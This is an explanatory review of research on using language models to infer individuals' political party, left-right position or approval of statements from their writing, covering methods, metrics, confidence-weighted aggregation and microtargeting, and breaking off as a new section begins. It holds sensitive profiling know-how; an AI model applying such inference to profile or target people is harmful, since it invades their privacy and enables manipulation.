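# Predicting a Person's Political Views from Text, and Its Use for Profiling and Targeting

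## What is being predicted, and how is success measured?

Political inference from text means estimating a person's political views from what they have written. Researchers attempted it well before chatbots existed, and they also used Facebook Likes, browsing histories and music listening records, which all carry information about private traits. Those older methods required gathering many labelled examples and training a program on them, whereas someone using a large language model only has to type an instruction. Political campaigns could use the results to help decide who should get which message, and a government could use them to look for its critics. Survey researchers have a more benign use, which is estimating answers they lack the time or money to collect.

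A large language model ("model" for short) is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text. It contains layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the program predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error when a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as learning from data rather than following hand-written instructions. If electric cars and Democrats appear together often enough in the training text, the weights come to reflect that link without a programmer entering a rule for it.

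Researchers apply models to politics in two main ways. Zero-shot use means giving the model an instruction but no training examples for the task. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, this way. They gave it a user's text and asked whether the user's position fitted the Republican or the Democratic Party better, with a confidence score from 1 to 5. Their smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, needed two sample answers to keep to the format, so its use was not quite zero-shot. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for one task. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes how two other researchers, Kim and Lee, fine-tuned a model on past rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Their model predicted people's missing answers well, but did less well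 on questions the survey had never asked.

### Party, position and approval

Ruth is an invented forum user. Over a few years she has posted about keeping an old pickup truck running, the food bank at her church, and a landlord who raised her rent twice in a year. She has never mentioned a party or a candidate. Someone who gives all her posts to a model could ask it for three different things.

One thing researchers predict is a person's political party. Lee and colleagues allowed two answers, Republican or Democratic, and applied the task to conversations about cars, religion, economics and other everyday topics as well as openly political ones.

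Another prediction target is a person's position on a left-right scale. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) estimates a user's leaning on a scale from -1 to 1, using at least 50 earlier comments. Users below -0.25 count as left-leaning, users above 0.25 as right-leaning, and everyone in between as moderate. A scale can represent moderates, whom a two-party question forces into one of two groups. However, researchers choose the cut-offs, and users at 0.24 and 0.26 get different labels.

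The last task is approval prediction, such as predicting whether Ruth would agree that cities should limit yearly rent increases. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tested a task of this kind with 100 US residents. GPT-4o read a participant's written answers about abortion and their ratings of four statements on the subject, then predicted their rating of a fifth. The paper's method for finding a few statements that represent a whole group's opinions depends on such predictions, because it keeps generating new statements and has to estimate who would agree with each one before anybody has seen it.

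Approval prediction, where it works, reveals much more than a party label. Ruth's truck and church might lead a model to label her a Republican, perhaps correctly, but the label wouldn't show that she would welcome a limit on rents, as her posts about the landlord suggest. Two party labels can't distinguish between the 1,024 possible patterns of answers to ten agree-or-disagree statements, and the answers can't simply be inferred from the label. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that Americans' general political views account for about 10% of the variation in their survey answers on gender roles, and about 1.5% on confidence in banks. Party will do better than that on some questions, but a campaign that wants to write to Ruth about rent needs to know her views on rent.

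All three tasks concern the politics of a person, which are easily confused with the politics of a text. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), which uses models to rate political and news content, treats users' own ideology as a separate problem. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), a Llama model told left-leaning from right-leaning statements with 98% accuracy on one collection and 84.5% on another. Those statements had a political side to detect, so the scores may not carry over to predicting a person's views from posts that have none, such as one about a truck's gearbox.

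### What the model receives

Ruth's case assumes that the model reads her own words. Many studies that promise "individual" predictions start from something else.

Some studies give the model a person's earlier survey answers. *Aplaud* (2026) defines the task as predicting a person's answers to some survey questions from the same person's answers to the others. A model that receives data about one real person and answers as that person would is often called a digital twin. The amount of data varies widely. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, compares twins that received an average of 175 questions and answers per person with versions that received seven demographic items, such as country, age, gender and marital status.

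Other studies give the model demographic data alone. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) defines the task as a function that takes a question, a list of possible answers and a basic demographic profile, and returns one answer. Two people with the same profile therefore get the same prediction, apart from random variation between runs, even if they disagree. In the "Single Individual" method of *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), the model answers as if it were a member of a demographic group, so no particular individual is involved.

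"Demographic" can also cover more than age and income. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models six facts about each respondent, including party identification. Chen and colleagues included both party and political views in their American profiles. These profiles already contain political information that a model would have to infer from Ruth's posts.

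*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares different inputs for the same people, users of the former debating site Debate.org. Nine fairly small models predicted whether each user would agree with statements such as "Euthanasia should be legal." With no information about the user, the average score was 50.5 on a scale where chance is about 50. Adding demographics raised it to 56.0, adding the user's earlier stances raised it to 56.5, and adding both raised it to 57.8. Here too, the sample profile lists a political ideology ("Libertarian"), so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate demographics from beliefs.

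### Where the correct answers come from

Nobody can score a prediction without an answer to compare it with, and each source of answers has its own weakness.

The most direct source for a person's political views is self-report. In the Debate.org data that Lee and colleagues used, 1,776 debaters identified as Republicans and 1,735 as Democrats. The test therefore covers only about 8% of the 42,906 debaters in the full dataset, and people who put their party on a public profile may well write more partisan prose than people who don't. A profile also records only one answer, so it can't show whether someone changed party during the years the debates cover, 2007 to 2018.

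Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums, has no field for users' party, so Lee and colleagues relied on community membership. They picked 1,000 users whose comments had earned positive average scores in the forum r/Conservative and labelled them Republicans, then did the same with r/democrats to label Democrats. They removed comments from those two forums before testing the models. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments and guessed each writer's side. They were right 85% of the time on average, and 92% of the time by majority vote. But all 50 comments came from the two partisan forums. The check shows that people whose comments are well received there sound like partisans, not how they vote, and a conservative who dislikes the Republican Party would be mislabelled. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both samples lean towards people who are unusually willing to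 reveal their side. Committed partisans are probably easier to tell apart than the general public, so scores on these samples may overstate how well the method would work more widely.

Approval prediction usually means predicting survey ratings, which are less reliable than they appear. Fish and colleagues asked participants how well a statement captured their view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". Four of the seven options are "well" or better, so the share of people who "approve" depends on which ratings count as approval. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a survey says, which is called acquiescence, and people change their answers when asked again. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a study of 1,052 Americans that accounted for these changes by scoring model predictions relative to each person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their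 own answers and a model matches 72%, the model scores 90%. Models given interviews with the participants came close to the participants' own consistency, and models given only demographic data did worse.

### Measures and baselines

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when most people give the same answer. If 80 out of 100 people approve of a statement, a program that always answers "approve" is right 80% of the time without using any information about them.

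Precision and recall expose the trick. Precision for "disapprove" is the share of people labelled "disapprove" who really do disapprove. Recall is the share of actual disapprovers whom the program finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Because it is low whenever either part is low, a program cannot earn a good score by labelling everyone or almost no one. Researchers often calculate F1 separately for each group and take the plain average, which they call macro F1. Now compare the lazy program with a model that also gets 80 people right, but a different 80:

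| | Always "approve" | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers found | 80 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Disapprovers found | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for "approve" | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for "disapprove" | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

The model labels 24 people as disapprovers, 12 of them correctly, so its precision is 50%. For a campaign looking for opponents of the statement, this is better than picking names at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The lazy program identifies no opponents. With two equally large groups, as in the party tests, random guessing has an expected macro F1 of about 0.5.

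"Always approve" is an example of a baseline, a simple method that a model has to beat before its score means much. Chen and colleagues built several. The simplest gives everyone the most common answer to the question. A demographic lookup gives the most common answer among people with the same profile, and a more demanding baseline is a conventional statistical model fitted to real survey data. On American attitudes, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time and the statistical model 62.2%. The best language model, working from demographics, also scored 58.9%, which might have seemed respectable without these baselines. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the best system in its comparison predicted about 40% of individual answers correctly across 277,500 pairs of respondents and questions. Chen and colleagues point out that SocioBench, the benchmark behind that figure, does not compare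 models with any simpler predictor, so it is unclear whether 40% is a good score.

Ratings on a scale need measures that give credit for near misses. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and the true rating; Fish and colleagues report 0.93 on their seven-point scale. Ordering accuracy is how often the model puts two predictions in the right order when their true ratings differ. Ties count as half, so a program that always gives the same rating scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 86.7% in the abortion study. Part of that score could come from knowing which statements are popular, so Fish and colleagues also compared different people's ratings of the same statement, where that knowledge doesn't help. GPT-4o scored 83.3% on this comparison, which is the relevant one for deciding whom to contact.

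Correlation across people similarly measures whether, in a whole population, those with higher predicted ratings actually give higher ones. It runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) calculated it within countries for 42 questions from the European Social Survey. The model's average was 0.027, while a regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached a median of 0.210, which is still modest. Correlation does not detect an error that is the same for everyone, so a model that places everyone exactly two points too high gets a perfect 1.

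The choice of measure can change which model looks best. When Huang and Lee had models predict whether people consider vaccines safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first of three on a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more heavily, and last on mean absolute error. Predicting a group's overall opinion is also different from predicting each person's. In the 80-to-20 example, a program that labelled 80 people "approve" at random would reproduce the group's opinion perfectly but be right about only 68% of individuals on average, compared with 80% for a program that labelled everyone "approve".

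### From prediction to effect

A correct prediction can change votes only if someone acts on it, usually through microtargeting, the practice that the Cambridge Analytica scandal made notorious. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes microtargeting as collecting personal data, finding groups likely to be susceptible to a message, and sending them tailored messages online. With language models, it helps to divide the work into five steps: collect a person's text, infer the person's views, choose the recipients, tailor the message, and deliver it.

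Dobber and colleagues illustrate the difference between regular targeting and microtargeting with the example of a Green Party campaigning in Amsterdam. If the party writes to everyone in a neighbourhood where it did well but turnout was low, it is using regular targeting. If it skips unlikely voters, and writes about solar panels to some residents and car-free streets to others, it is microtargeting. *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a party that shows families its policy on family aid and students its policy on student benefits. Neither example needs a language model, and it takes little inference to tell that a student is interested in student benefits.

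Each step can fail on its own. Ruth may post under a name that nobody can connect to an address or an advertising account. The model may predict her views wrongly, and even if it predicts them correctly, she may never vote. She may scroll past a message about rent, or she may read it and be persuaded no more than she would be by the party's standard leaflet, in which case inferring her views was wasted work.

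A hypothetical campaign collects posts by 1,000 forum users but can match only 400 of the users to accounts it can reach. The model classifies 75% of those 400 correctly, which leaves 300, and half of them notice the message. The campaign has therefore reached 150 people with a correctly chosen message, and its gain is whatever that message achieves beyond an ordinary one. Raising the model's accuracy to 90% would increase the 150 to 180, while matching 800 accounts with the original model would increase it to 300.

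## How well can a model tell a person's political side from ordinary writing?

The 75% accuracy in that example was invented, but it falls within the range that researchers have measured. A real system's accuracy depends largely on whose writing researchers test it on. People working with Facebook and Twitter data found this out before language models came into use.

### Likes and tweets

The best-known early result came from Facebook Likes rather than writing. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who between them had liked 55,814 different things. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers, each summarising a pattern of Likes that tend to go together, and fitted a statistical model to make predictions from those numbers. Some of the informative Likes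 had no obvious connection with politics. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to hold Democratic views.

The paper reports an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 85% for telling Democrats from Republicans. This means that if someone picks one Democrat and one Republican at random, there is an 85% chance that the program gives the Republican the more Republican score. A campaign usually has to label one person at a time, which is harder. If the scores within each party follow bell curves of equal width, and the parties are equally large, an AUC of 85% corresponds to labelling about 77% of individuals correctly.

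*Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) showed that several earlier Twitter studies, which had reported accuracy above 90%, tested their classifiers on users who were unusually easy to classify. Cohen and Ruths assembled 397 American politicians, 1,837 users who stated their side in their profile, and 262 users who mentioned politics without declaring a side. To label the last group, paid workers read up to ten political tweets per user, and the researchers kept only users on whom at least three of five workers agreed. The same type of classifier correctly classified 91% of the politicians, 84% of the self-declared partisans and 68% of the undeclared users. Even the undeclared users were more political than most, since only about 3% of the 10,000 ordinary accounts originally sampled qualified for that group.

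Vocabulary explains much of the drop. Among politicians, the topics typical of Republicans and of Democrats overlapped by 37%; among the undeclared users they overlapped by 61%, which left a word-counting program little to work with. Nor could researchers get round the problem by training a program on politicians, who are easy to label, and then using it on everybody else. Classifiers trained on one group and tested on another scored between 54% and 72%. (The paper's introduction gives 11% for one of these tests, which doesn't match its own table. A two-way classifier that was wrong 89% of the time would in fact be very useful, because one could simply reverse its answers.)

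The labels for the undeclared users were still other people's guesses. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, asked the users themselves. They recruited 3,938 Twitter users through a survey and had them place themselves on a seven-point scale from "very conservative" to "very liberal". For comparison, they collected 13,651 users who followed four prominent politicians of one side and none of four from the other, which is close to how earlier studies had found their partisans. A classifier that looked only at political terms gave these results:

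| Groups to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Followers of one side's politicians | 0.97 |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 0.79 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.68 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 0.59 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the classifier could barely separate the moderates. Political words made up between 2.6% and 3% of what the politicians' followers wrote, but less than 0.4% of what people in the middle of the scale wrote. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' best method placed users on the correct point of the seven-point scale 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer. Most of the errors were only one point out, but errors of that size will confuse many moderate conservatives with people who have no side.

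### What Lee and colleagues did

The programs in both Twitter studies had to learn from labelled users and relied heavily on word choice. A language model starts with associations from its training text and can interpret words in context. In 2024, *Language Models Model Us* described giving GPT-3.5 about 300 words from people's dating profiles. The model correctly identified the writer's gender 86% of the time and whether they had a college education 79% of the time, but the experiment did not cover politics.

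Lee and colleagues tested predictions of political side on the 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated a party and on 1,992 Reddit users, whom they labelled by the partisan forum where their comments had been well received. Each of the 22,265 Debate.org texts contained everything a user wrote in one debate. Reddit comments are often only a few words long, so the researchers took up to 100 recent comments per user and joined those from the same forum into one text. This produced 45,960 texts, or about 23 per user.

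Debate.org users had sorted their debates into 23 subjects, such as politics, religion and music. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into the same subjects based on their descriptions. Lee and colleagues treated everything outside "Politics" as general conversation.

The prompt required a party and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and did not allow "neither" or "don't know". The model received one text at a time, without the user's other texts.

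From a single text, GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where random guessing would give about 0.5. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.619 and 0.534, so on Reddit it was hardly better than chance. GPT-4o's results varied widely with its confidence rating, from close to chance at its lowest confidence to an F1 score above 0.8 at its highest. Someone using the model can therefore tell from the rating which guesses to trust, and Lee and colleagues used it to combine all of a person's texts into one prediction.

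| GPT-4o, F1 score | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| All of a user's general texts | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| All of a user's political texts | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Political writing is the easiest to classify, as one would expect. The 0.799 for Reddit users' comments in forums supposedly about other subjects is more surprising. It is much higher than the 0.685 on Debate.org, probably partly because the average Reddit user had 21 general texts and the average debater had about five. Debaters may also argue for positions they don't hold.

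Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on 80% of the texts, then tested both these and the language models on the remaining 20%. On general Reddit writing, GPT-4o scored 0.689 per user and the best conventional classifier scored 0.619. On Debate.org, the scores were 0.649 and about 0.60. GPT-4o's scores are lower here than in the table, probably because the test portion contained only about a fifth of each user's texts. For single general texts on Debate.org, GPT-4o did not significantly outperform a simple method based on word counts.

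Part of GPT-4o's lead comes from how the researchers combined the texts. They used confidence ratings for the language models but a majority vote for the conventional classifiers, on the grounds that these don't report confidence. With a majority vote for both, the Reddit scores are 0.642 and 0.619, a much smaller gap. Logistic regression, one of the conventional methods, does produce a probability with each answer, so it might have gained from the same treatment. The larger difference is that only the conventional classifiers needed thousands of labelled texts.

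### Combining a person's texts

Suppose that Ruth, the forum user with the old pickup truck, has posted in five Reddit forums, and that a model makes these guesses, with its confidence in brackets:

- truck repair: Republican (2)
- church life: Republican (2)
- renters' problems: Democratic (5)
- gardening: Republican (1)
- news from her city: Democratic (4)

Lee and colleagues compared three ways of turning such a list into one answer. A majority vote counts each guess once. The confidence-weighted method gives each guess a weight equal to its confidence and calculates

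$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, y_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence for text $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a Republican guess and 0 for a Democratic one. A score above 0.5 means Republican. The maximum-confidence method throws away everything except the texts with the highest confidence and takes a majority vote among those.

| Method | Calculation for Ruth | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 Republican, 2 Democratic | Republican |
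| Confidence-weighted | (2 + 2 + 1) / 14 = 0.36 | Democratic |
| Maximum-confidence | only the renters' forum counts | Democratic |

The two confidence-based methods can also give different results. With one Democratic guess at confidence 5 and two Republican guesses at confidence 4, the weighted score is 8/13, or 0.62, which means Republican, but the maximum-confidence method gives Democratic.

A majority vote does badly because uninformative texts can outvote an informative one. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on one revealing text from a user, but guesses at random on the user's four other texts, which are about gardening and the like. A majority vote over all five is right only 63% of the time, compared with 85% for the revealing text alone, and collecting more gardening posts doesn't help.

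The maximum-confidence method performed best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, website and type of text that Lee and colleagues tried. Its advantage over the weighted method was trivial on Debate.org (0.685 against 0.682 for general texts) and somewhat larger on Reddit (0.799 against 0.772). With this method, GPT-4o's final answer for the average Reddit user was based on only 2.4 of their 21 general texts.

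Most of what people write in general forums may therefore reveal very little about their politics, but the prediction can still succeed if they say something revealing in two or three places. Avoiding politics in nineteen forums out of twenty gives a person little protection. Relying on so few comments also makes the method fragile. If the model misreads one sarcastic comment and rates its confidence at 5, that comment can decide the label, no matter how much evidence points the other way.

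### Which subjects and words carry the signal

Some topics reveal more about a person's politics than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from users' texts about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 from their texts about politics. It scored somewhat lower on science (0.698) and health (0.687), and lower still on sports, music, fashion and films. The order was similar for both language models, and topics that were more revealing on one website tended to be more revealing on the other (a correlation of 0.67 for GPT-4o). Entertainment was more revealing on Reddit than on Debate.org. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the Reddit comments are more recent and lifestyle topics have become more political.

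Predictions were better for subjects whose texts resembled political texts in content (a correlation of 0.57 on Debate.org) and for subjects that shared many users with politics (a correlation of 0.63). It is hard to say which matters more, because people who often argue about politics use their political vocabulary when they discuss other subjects, such as vaccines, so the two measures rise together.

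The researchers looked for words that signal a writer's politics by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts in a subject that contained a given word. Average confidence was low for "penny" in economics, "foods" in health and "car" in cars. It was high for "tax", "abortion" and "climate" in their subjects, but also for some words with no political definition, such as "Tesla" in cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o also classified texts containing high-confidence words most accurately.

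Some of these words are useful simply because one side uses them more. Lee and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

$$f = \frac{r}{r + d}$$

Here $r$ is the word's share of everything Republicans wrote, and $d$ is its share of everything Democrats wrote. If a word makes up 1 in 10,000 words by Republicans and 3 in 10,000 by Democrats, the ratio is 0.25. In the Reddit car forums, Democrats used "EV" and "Rivian", a maker of electric trucks, at a clearly higher rate than Republicans did.

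Other high-confidence words had ratios near 0.5, including "abortion" in health debates and "minimum wage" in economics. Both sides use these words about equally often, so a program cannot infer the writer's side by counting them, but the sentences around them differ. One person writes that a higher minimum wage would close the diner on the corner, and another that nobody can pay rent on the minimum wage. The term identifies a subject on which the parties disagree, and the rest of the sentence shows where the writer stands. A language model can use the whole sentence, which helps explain how it can work without a list of partisan words.

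The averages don't prove that GPT-4o relied on any particular word. A text that mentions abortion probably contains other clues, so the average for that word reflects those clues too. To isolate the word's effect, researchers would have to remove or replace it and see whether the guess changed.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found subtler signals in their survey sample. Compared with very liberal users, very conservative ones wrote more about God, prayer and family, and expressed more positive emotion. Very liberal users wrote more about racism and feminism. They also used more adverbs, conjunctions and comparisons, which few people would think to hide. These tendencies were weak, with correlations of 0.25 or less, and Ruth's posts about the food bank at her church could easily have come from a Democrat.

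The general category on Reddit also contained some texts that most people would call political, because forums were sorted by their descriptions. For example, r/FOXNEWS counted as news, r/MarchAgainstNazis as society and r/climateskeptics as science. To check how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise political texts, applied it to the half of the users it had not been trained on, and removed the general texts it flagged. GPT-4o's score for general writing then fell slightly on Debate.org, from 0.685 to 0.670, and much more on Reddit, from 0.799 to 0.722.

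Lee and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust, and 0.722 is far above chance. It is a better estimate than 0.799 of what ordinary Reddit conversation reveals, but it may still be too high. The filter for Reddit was not very accurate (its F1 score was 0.673) and probably missed some political texts. The timing may also have raised the result, because the researchers selected their Reddit users in September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election, when politics was probably appearing in more forums than usual.

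### Beyond willing American partisans

The test used equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but real populations can be unevenly split and include people who support neither party. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has 300 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 400 who support neither. A model that is right about 80% of the partisans labels 480 of them correctly and 120 wrongly. Because the prompt allows only two answers, the model also labels each of the other 400 a Democrat or a Republican, so only 480 of its 1,000 labels are correct. Discarding low-confidence guesses would remove many of the 400, but Lee and colleagues couldn't measure how many because their data included only partisans.

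A better prompt would help somewhat. *Polarization by Default* (2026), a study of how language models select social media posts, used a prompt with five positions from left to right, an "unknown" option, and an instruction not to guess when the evidence is insufficient. This suits a population in which many people never reveal a side, but it also makes high accuracy harder to achieve, because the model has to separate the centre from the centre-left.

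When groups differ in size, a model can be less accurate than a guess that always picks the largest group, even with only two or three possible answers. In the dating-profile experiment, *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5 identified sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, while answering "straight" for everybody would have been right 93% of the time. The model had found clues but gave them far too much weight, as if every answer were equally common. A model that labels people's politics could make the same mistake in a town where nine out of ten vote the same way.

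Accuracy also depends on who is in the sample. The willing partisans whom Lee and colleagues tested resemble the self-declared users whom Cohen and Ruths classified with 84% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 68% for undeclared users, and the 2017 survey results suggest that moderates are even harder to classify. Subtracting the same 16 points from GPT-4o's results would not be a reliable correction, because a language model may handle varied vocabulary better than the older classifiers did. A fair test would need a random sample of people who report their politics in a survey and share their posts, including people who rarely mention politics.

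Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The Debate.org data, including users' stated parties, was on a public web page, and the developers have not disclosed what GPT-4o and Llama were trained on. Lee and colleagues say they can't fully separate what the models inferred from a user's text from what the models had learned in training. The dating-profile experiment had the same problem, so the researchers also tested GPT-3.5 on student essays too recent for it to have seen. Accuracy on gender fell from 90% to 80%, so most of the ability remained. The drop may only mean that student essays on set topics contain less information about their writers than dating profiles do.

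OpenAI has released two generations of models since GPT-4o, and these might well do better. But the evidence that more capable models are better at this task is mixed. GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama in most of the comparisons, but on the filtered Reddit texts Llama scored 0.745 and GPT-4o 0.722. *Language Models Model Us* found no clear difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on personal traits, though it cites earlier research in which larger models consistently did better. A better model also won't help if a person's posts contain no sign of a political preference.

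Improving the procedure may help as much as improving the model. *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on posts from a political forum, where sarcasm and missing context make single posts hard to interpret. The researchers gave the models a profile summarising each user's earlier posts, including the user's leaning, favourite topics and habits of language. Profiles built from well-chosen political posts gave better results than those built from a larger number of random posts. This fits with the success of the maximum-confidence method on Reddit, although the result comes from a forum for political discussion.

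Lee and colleagues, by contrast, showed the model only one text at a time. Each judgement contributed only a party and a number from 1 to 5 to the final answer, so the model couldn't combine clues from different texts. A mention of a truck, a mention of a church and an angry post about rent might mean more together than separately. A system that reads everything at once could use such combinations, and some systems can now fetch a person's posts on their own. How much accuracy this would add for everyday writing is an open question.

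All of these tests used English text, mostly by Americans, whose two parties' supporters now differ in religion, cars and music as well as policy. Lee and colleagues leave other countries to future research, and the existing evidence on them is indirect. *Parsimonious data*, a 2017 study, used a single Facebook Like to predict how people vote in multi-party systems, but a Like can be an open endorsement, unlike an ordinary post about a gearbox.

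With six or seven parties, random guessing would be right about 15% of the time, rather than 50%, so a score that looks poor by American standards may be respectable. Supporters of neighbouring parties may also share much of their vocabulary and way of life, which makes them hard to tell apart. Similarly, when the Twitter classifiers were wrong, they were usually off by one point on the seven-point scale. A model might still easily tell whether a writer is on the left or right, but a party competing with its nearest neighbour for votes needs to know which of the two the writer favours.

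To match a person's stated opinions to a party, a model also needs accurate information about what the parties stand for, though it can pick up on a writer's tastes and vocabulary without it. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for German public services, includes a test of how accurately they reproduce the official positions of German parties. The best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.671, and GPT-4o scored 0.624. Among European models, the median was about 0.59 for medium-sized and large ones but only 0.31 for small ones. Someone in Germany who used a small model to do this matching privately on a laptop would therefore be relying on a tool that gets party positions wrong more often than not.

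## Can a model predict whether a person will approve of a given statement?

Matching a voter to a party, even perfectly, does not show which of the party's proposals the voter likes. Predicting that takes a different kind of system. Much of the work on these systems comes from research on democratic deliberation, which aims to help people with conflicting views agree on a text.

A language model can write hundreds of drafts of a statement within minutes, but few people would want to read and rate them all. If a program can estimate how each member of a group would rate each draft, the members only need to see the best few. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* mentions several tools for deliberation, including some that represent individual people's judgements, and notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well these tools work.

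The part that predicts ratings, which a mediator needs to find a statement that everyone in a group can accept, could also help a campaign find the statement that a particular voter will like best.

### A reward model trained on opinions and ratings

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built a reward model, a program that scores a text by how much someone would like it. Reward models usually score texts for a single typical user, but this one also takes as input the opinion of the person whose reaction it predicts.

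In each round, four or five people in the UK read a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" and typed their opinions. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, used the opinions to draft statements that the group might agree on. In the training rounds, each person rated their agreement with six drafts on a seven-point scale, which gave 15 pairs of drafts to compare. The researchers discarded pairs with equal ratings and the ratings of people who were inconsistent when they rated the same draft twice. They trained the reward model on the remaining pairs to predict which draft a person had rated higher, given the question, that person's opinion and the two drafts.

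In the usual form of this training, the model gives each draft a score $s$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers draft A to draft B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two points means 88%.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same person. If the model added five points to every score it gave Ruth, its predictions about her would stay the same, and training would not correct the error. The scores are therefore better suited to deciding which of several leaflets Ruth would like best than to deciding which of a thousand people would like one leaflet best, because training never compares Ruth with anyone else. Bakker and colleagues do compare scores across people when they average them over a group, and they say this is a simplifying assumption.

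For a new group, the system writes 16 draft statements, scores each one for every member, and keeps the one with the highest average. A rule that protects dissenters would instead keep the draft whose lowest score is highest. If one draft scores 6, 6 and 1 and another scores 4, 4 and 4, the protective rule would choose the second, even though the first has the higher average. In practice, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to the ratings, even those of the least satisfied members. The 16 drafts may have been too similar, or the scores may not have been accurate enough about dissenters for the rule to matter.

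Picking the best of 16 drafts led to modestly higher agreement than taking a single draft from the same writing model. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the gain was less than a third of that from fine-tuning the writing model on highly rated statements.

People may also approve of a statement because it is well written or inoffensive, even if it ignores what they think. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues silently left out the opinions of one or two members of five-person groups, then showed the resulting statements to everyone. The members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Both sets of members rated the quality of the statements about the same, so the omission seems to have affected the content rather than the style.

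An effect of 0.47 points is small, but in about half of the rounds all members started on the same side of the question, so leaving out one opinion could make little difference. The reward model may account for only part of the effect, because the writing model also read the opinions.

Many of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report on experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The topics included some that divide the British public, such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Tessler and colleagues suggest uses ranging from contract negotiations to citizens' assemblies.

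*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Habermas Machine selects a statement. A model predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The system does this four times, for a total of 64 drafts. The real members then make the final choice by ranking the four winners, without seeing the other 60 drafts.

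The voting rule also affects whose predicted preferences count. Chooi and colleagues object that the Habermas Machine's rule lets a slight majority override a minority. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was true on average and is not guaranteed for any particular group. They propose giving every subset of a group's members veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of the members could block a draft if they all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it.

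Both systems predict each person's approval separately before combining the predictions. A profiler could leave out the voting and store each prediction with the person's name, producing a list of who is likely to approve of what. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model to persuade anyone and collected no information that could identify participants, but they warn that a system able to persuade could learn to present arguments manipulatively. A campaign would also have difficulty getting comparable data, because the study's paid volunteers wrote down an opinion on the exact question, which few voters have done for a campaign.

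### Prompting with a person's own answers

Fish and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with everything a participant had told them and had it predict the participant's next answer. They did not use a specially trained reward model.

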